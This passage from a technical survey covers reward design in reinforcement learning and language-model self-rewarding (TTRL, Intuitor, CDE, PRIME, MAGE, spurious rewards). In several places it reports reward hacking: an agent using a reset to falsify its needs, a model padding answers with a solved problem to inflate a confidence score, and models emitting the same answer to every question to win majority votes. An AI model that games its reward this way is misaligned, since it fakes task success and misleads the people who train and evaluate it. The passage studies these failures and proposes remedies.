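*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between changing the reward function, as when an agent rewrites the code that calculates its reward, and changing the information the function receives, as when a self-driving car exploits a GPS fault to appear to be at its destination. Metoyer's reset changes the information, because the reward formula stays the same but the needs it reads are false. The hallucination trick of Motif's agents in NetHack was of the same kind, but those agents did learn to carry it out.

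Everitt and colleagues analyse when tampering would increase an agent's reward, and leave incentives that arise from intrinsic rewards to future work. Metoyer's results show a different risk, because under both rewards an ideal agent would gain a little by tampering and still do the task, but a real learner with the same incentives failed at it. Burda's television had also slowed learning, but a prediction-error bonus does not limit the agent to a small gain.

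The search could not have screened out a reward with this weakness, because no agent had a reset action while it ran. It may have screened out another exploit. In the earlier study, when the needs refilled quickly, agents often dropped the key and picked it up again to earn more reward. Agents could have done the same during the search, and both rewards it produced give nothing for pickups after the first one or two. Metoyer therefore recommends including foreseeable exploits, such as a reset, in the environments used for a search.

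One remedy that Everitt's group proposes is to base the reward on the full history of the agent's actions and observations, so that it doesn't depend on a single reading the agent can falsify. This would not require a new search. In DoorKey, the program could compute the needs from its record of views, pickups, drops and toggles. Pressing "done" would then leave the needs unchanged and earn nothing. Metoyer did not test this.

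## Language models that reward their own answers

In Motif and Eureka, a language model helps make the reward for a separate agent. A language model can also be the agent, with its own outputs supplying part or all of its reward.

The model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the question plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, the model answers questions such as maths problems, and a program compares its final answer with the correct one. The task reward is 1 if they match and usually 0 if they don't. An answer can run to thousands of tokens, but only the last one earns a reward, so the reward is sparse. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, point out that such a reward can let a model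 learn from a faulty solution that happens to end in the right number, and doesn't show which steps of a good solution helped.

Many of the experiments below use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer gets an advantage:

A = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

Training makes an answer's tokens more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if the advantage is negative. If every answer in the group gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question.

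RLVR also needs an answer key, which people usually have to supply. Majority voting and confidence rewards replace the key. Exploration bonuses and step rewards still use it, but are meant to help the model learn more from each graded answer.

### Voting on the correct answer

When a model answers a maths question many times, its most common answer tends to be right more often than a single answer. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, used this to train models on test questions without the answer key. Their method, Test-Time Reinforcement Learning, samples answers y₁ to y_N, treats the most common one, y\*, as correct, and sets

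r(yᵢ) = 1 if yᵢ = y\*, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the correct answer is 12 and the model samples eight answers. The table shows what happens when the vote is right, when it is wrong and the answers are scattered, and when it is wrong and most answers agree.

| Eight answers | Voted answer | Advantage of the voted answer | Advantage of the others | Rewards that match the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
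| 12, 12, 12, 12, 9, 9, 7, 15 | 12 | 1 | −1 | 8 of 8 |
| 9, 9, 12, 3, 7, 15, 20, 31 | 9 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 5 of 8 |
| 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 12, 12, 7 | 9 | 0.77 | −1.29 | 1 of 8 |

When the vote is right, training is the same as with the answer key. In the second row the vote is wrong, but five other wrong answers still correctly get 0. Zuo's group calls this a "Lucky Hit" and uses it to explain why the method works on hard questions. In one test, the vote was right on only 37% of questions at the start of training, yet 92% of the rewards were correct because the model's wrong answers were scattered.

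That 92% makes the training signal look better than it is. In the second row, training makes only the two 9s more likely and makes the correct answer, 12, less likely. If the rewards had come from the answer key, the single 12 would have had an advantage of 2.65 and every other answer would have had a negative advantage.

The test used the seven-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the 30 competition problems of AIME 2024. The program sampled 64 answers per question for the vote and trained on 32 of them. Accuracy on the same 30 problems rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. Separate training on each of four benchmarks raised average accuracy from 31.1% to 54.9%, although accuracy on the science test GPQA fell slightly. After training, the model's single answers were more accurate than the original model's majority votes, so it had done more than learn to reproduce those votes.

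The method depends on what the model already knows. Zuo's group trained a smaller Qwen model separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. Accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2% on the easiest level, but only from 22.3% to 39.2% on the hardest.

### Rewarding confidence

Voting needs answers that a program can compare, which rules out most essays and many other tasks. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, instead rewarded the model for being confident. At each position *i* in an answer, the model assigns a probability p_ij to every token *j* in its vocabulary. For an answer of n tokens and a vocabulary of size V, the reward is

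self-certainty = −(1/(nV)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ log(V × p_ij).

Self-certainty is calculated from the model's token probabilities, without checking whether the answer is right. It is zero if the model assigns every token the same probability, and it grows as the probabilities become more uneven. With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give a self-certainty of 0.43, while 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 2.08.

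Their method, Intuitor, uses this number as the reward in GRPO. Zhao's group trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 maths problems, sampling seven answers per problem. The table shows percentage accuracy on two maths tests and two programming tests.

| Reward in training | MATH-500 | GSM8K | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.4 | 67.3 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Answer key | 63.6 | 82.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
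| Most common answer | 63.6 | 82.0 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 61.2 | 79.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Intuitor did almost as well as training with an answer key in maths and better in programming, which the model had not been trained on. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model becomes more confident by writing out its reasoning in more detail, and that this carries over to code.

A model can also exploit this reward. In one experiment, a fixed copy of the original model calculated the self-certainty. After about 100 updates, the model in training had learned to append a second, already solved problem to its answer, which raised its reward while its accuracy collapsed. This did not happen in the runs where the model in training calculated the self-certainty itself.

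### A bonus for surprising answers

A language model in RLVR often settles early on one way of solving problems. In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) first tried to prevent this with the hashed counts that Tang's group had used in Atari games. But most solutions were given the same hash code or neighbouring ones, so the counts hardly distinguished different lines of reasoning.

They then used the model's own surprise at what it had written. For an answer *o* of T tokens, the bonus is

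B = −(1/T) × Σ log π(o_t | the question and earlier tokens),

which is high when the model gave its own words a low probability. A model could earn this bonus by writing nonsense, so Dai's group limited it to a fraction of the task reward r:

total reward = r + ω × min(|r|/κ, αB).

Here α scales the bonus, κ sets the limit, and ω usually shrinks during training. Suppose ω = 1, κ = 2 and α = 0.5. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns −1.

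| Answer | B | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and confident | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Correct and surprising | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Wrong and confident | 0.2 | −0.9 |
| Wrong and surprising | 1.2 | −0.5 |

The bonus favours unusual correct answers and penalises confident mistakes the most. With these settings, no wrong answer can earn more than a correct one. The bonus affects mistakes differently only if their reward is negative. If a wrong answer earned 0, the limit |r|/κ would also be 0, and all mistakes would score the same.

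Dai's group built a second bonus for PPO, which also learns a value estimate. Several value estimators share one network but train on different samples of the data, and the bonus is the standard deviation of their estimates. The group proved that, under simplifying assumptions, this bonus approximates a count bonus.

Adding the bonuses to GRPO and PPO improved scores on four maths benchmarks. The gain on the AIME tests was about 3 points, or one more problem solved out of 30.

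CDE favours uncertain answers, while Intuitor favours confident ones. Both can help because CDE still uses the answer key, so surprise mainly affects how much reward a correct answer gets. Dai and colleagues also found that under plain GRPO, the model's confidence gradually stopped tracking whether it was right. This is a concern for any method that relies on confidence alone, although Zhao's group found that their trained model was still more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones.

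### A reward for every token

PRIME, the method of Cui and colleagues, turns the final mark into a reward for each token. It uses two extra copies of the starting model. One, π_ref, never changes. The other, π_φ, is a reward model that keeps learning. The reward for token y_t is

r(y_t) = β × log [π_φ(y_t | earlier tokens) / π_ref(y_t | earlier tokens)].

To train π_φ, the program adds up these rewards over the whole answer and converts the sum S into a predicted chance of being correct, 1/(1 + e^−S). It then adjusts π_φ to bring the prediction closer to the actual mark. For example, take β = 1 and an answer of three tokens. If π_φ gives them probabilities of 0.75, 0.2 and 0.5, and π_ref gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, the rewards are 0.41, −0.69 and 0. They add up to −0.29, which converts to a predicted chance of 43%. If the answer is correct, training raises the probabilities that π_φ gives to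 these tokens. Over many answers, tokens that appear mainly in correct solutions come to have positive rewards.

Unlike return redistribution, PRIME changes the total reward because it adds the token rewards to the final mark. It requires the answer key but no marks for individual steps.

Cui's group started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, fine-tuned it on 230,000 worked examples, and then trained it on a pool of 150,000 maths and programming questions. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

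| Training | Updates | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0 | 28.8% |
| Final mark only | 240 | 36.9% |
| PRIME | 240 | 41.0% |
| PRIME | 592 | 43.9% |

The gain after 240 updates was uneven. PRIME was ahead by 5 points on MATH-500 but level on AIME 2024.

Later work questions how well the reward for a single token reflects that token's contribution. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) points out that PRIME trains its reward model to judge whole answers but then uses it to judge unfinished ones. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes the token rewards as noisy and rewards whole turns of a conversation instead. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) applies the same log ratio to an agent's complete actions.

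### Improving from one attempt to the next

An agent that shops on a website or solves a puzzle acts over many turns and may get several attempts. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, trained a language model to use early attempts to prepare for later ones. After each attempt, the model writes a note on what went wrong and what to try next, and it can read all its earlier notes during the next attempt. The reward for attempt *n* is the improvement in task return R over the previous attempt:

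rewardₙ = Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁, with R₀ = 0.

If three attempts have returns of 0.8, 0.3 and 1, the rewards are 0.8, −0.5 and 0.7. They add up to 1, the return of the last attempt, because the earlier returns cancel. The agent can therefore try something risky in the second attempt without lowering its total reward, provided it does well in the third. In training, the earlier returns cancel only approximately, because MAGE multiplies rewards from later attempts by a discount factor of 0.6.

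Yang's group used MAGE to train Qwen3-4B on groups of three attempts and tested it on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The share of tasks the agent had solved at least once rose from 66.4% after one attempt to 100% by the fifth, while the best competing method reached 79.7%. MAGE's lead was much smaller in a simulated household, at 91.4% against 89.8%, and it tied with the best competitor in a simple poker game.

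An agent can also learn across attempts without a specially designed reward. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) rewarded the agent only for the number of tasks it completed and ignored all step rewards, to avoid giving it something to exploit. In two games not used in training, their Qwen3-14B agent matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which newer models have since overtaken.

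### The reward rises and accuracy falls

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used the same majority-vote reward as TTRL but on a much larger set of questions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 17,398 competition problems, with 32 answers per problem, and tested it on other problems. At first, accuracy rose about as fast as it did when they trained with the answer key. It peaked after 400 to 600 updates, at roughly twice the starting level, and then collapsed, while training with the answer key continued to improve the model.

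The self-generated reward jumped when accuracy collapsed. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to every question. This policy is optimal under the reward because if all 32 answers are identical, they all match the majority and each earns 1. Answering every question correctly is much harder and earns no more reward.

Shafayat's group saw no such collapse when they trained on the same 30 AIME 2024 problems that Zuo's group had used. They suggest that the model soon gives the same answer every time to any given problem, so all its advantages become zero and learning stops before it finds the universal answer. TTRL's gains on a small, fixed set of questions are therefore real, but they don't show that a model can keep improving this way on an endless supply of new ones.

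He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), a group that included several of TTRL's developers, reached a similar conclusion in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* They compared rewards based on agreement with rewards based on confidence. With every method, accuracy rose and then fell, and the timing depended more on the model's initial knowledge than on the details of the method. This casts doubt on the stability that Zhao's group reported for Intuitor, since training may have stopped before accuracy began to fall.

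According to He and colleagues, these rewards reinforce the answers a model already tends to give. If each round of training multiplies the odds of the most common answer by *e* (about 2.72), an answer that starts with a 25% share rises to 48%, 71% and 87% over three rounds, whether it is right or wrong. The model therefore improves if its most common answers are mostly right and gets worse otherwise. The group uses this weakness as a test, because the number of updates before collapse predicts how much a model will gain from training with an answer key.

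### Keeping the vote honest

Shafayat's group tried three remedies. Checking accuracy on a small labelled set, 1% of the training problems, showed them when to stop training. Training on the one-third of problems with the most agreement among the model's answers delayed the collapse. They also took all the votes once, from the original model, and kept them as a fixed answer key. Training then remained stable and did about as well as with changing votes.

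Keeping the reward fixed helped here but failed for Zhao's group, whose model learned to exploit a fixed scorer. This is probably because a stored answer stays the same whatever the model writes, while a fixed scorer gives a score to any text, including padding nobody anticipated.

Other remedies bring in evidence from outside the vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses external tools to check answers, so that a popular wrong answer doesn't gain votes in every round. *Co-rewarding* (2025) takes the reward from a different version of the question or from a source separate from the current model. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a vote only when agreement is strong, and otherwise focuses on ruling out unlikely answers. He's group found early evidence that a model can keep improving without collapsing if it checks its answers on tasks where checking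 is easier than solving.

The problem was still open in November 2026. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that no one had formally explained when such votes can be trusted, and tries to do so.

### Improvement from random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) raised a different doubt in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO using five rewards, some of them deliberately useless. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 was 49.4% before training.

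| An answer earns 1 if | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| It is correct | 29.1 |
| It matches the original model's majority vote | 27.1 |
| It matches a label known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| It puts something in the required answer box | 13.8 |

Training with random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain from training with correct ones. Llama and OLMo models trained in the same way usually improved little or got worse.

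Shao's group traced part of the effect to the model's use of code in its solutions, which they call code reasoning. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 65% of its solutions as Python code, although it could not run the code. Those solutions were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training on useless rewards raised the share of code above 90%. This increase cannot explain the whole gain, because if each kind of solution had kept its original accuracy, writing every solution as code would have raised overall accuracy only from 49.4% to 60.9%.

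Random rewards affect training even though their advantages should average out to zero. In the 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, a rule in GRPO that stops reinforcing a change once a token's probability has moved too far in one update. If the limit is 20% in either direction, a token with a probability of 0.9 would be clipped at 0.72 on the way down and 1.08 on the way up. Because no probability can exceed 1, clipping can stop the token's fall but not its rise, so random rewards tend to make likely tokens more likely. A token with a probability of 0.1 has limits of 0.08 and 0.12, so clipping can stop it in both directions.

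### Other explanations for the gain

Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that Qwen's gains from useless rewards came from remembered benchmark problems, and that on a new, clean benchmark only correct rewards gave steady improvement. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems after seeing the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B.

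Chen and colleagues reply in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) that random rewards can also help without such contamination. They agree that clipping makes the model's outputs less varied, but found that this alone isn't enough to improve accuracy. *Checking the Checkers* lists model strength as a third explanation, based on evidence that the clipping effect is too small to guide learning and that some models other than Qwen also gain. As of October 2026, it describes the question as open because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping rules.

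*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), also from October, shows that the questions matter as well as the model. Its experiments replaced maths problems with random tokens and gave random rewards. The results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. The paper's explanation is that a prompt can bring out useful behaviour, which random updates then sometimes reinforce.

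The models' scores before training are also in dispute. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results for the same models, and found discrepancies. If the original model's score is too low, training can seem to teach reasoning when it only teaches the model to answer in the expected form. Intuitor, for example, raised Qwen2.5-1.5B from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K, but the original model had mostly answered the chat prompts with repetitive nonsense.

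### How much of the gains is left

These findings affect TTRL most directly, because its best-known result used Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In the experiment by Shao's group, majority-vote rewards beat rewards assigned by coin toss by only 5.7 points on MATH-500. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models, rewards based on the answer key did clearly better than the others, which changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

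Shao's group also tried TTRL on ten models and found that it worked consistently on Qwen models but often failed on others. Zuo's group responded to the warning by testing more models. TTRL raised Llama 3.1 8B from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500. On AIME 2024, it raised a Llama model already trained to reason from 51.7% to 69.2%, but a Mistral model fell from 0.8% to 0%. TTRL can therefore help models other than Qwen, but the gains vary too much for results on one family of models to show that it works in general.

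Random rewards have also failed in some tests on Qwen. In experiments by Zhao's group, they led to collapse, while self-certainty gave steady gains. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) found that random rewards did clearly worse than a confidence reward, TTRL and Intuitor on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

This objection applies less to PRIME, although PRIME also started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Its comparison model had the same starting point, the same number of updates and the answer key, so any improvement that training brings regardless of the reward should have helped both models equally. PRIME's 4.1-point lead over that model is therefore better evidence for the token rewards than its 12.2-point gain over the fine-tuned model.
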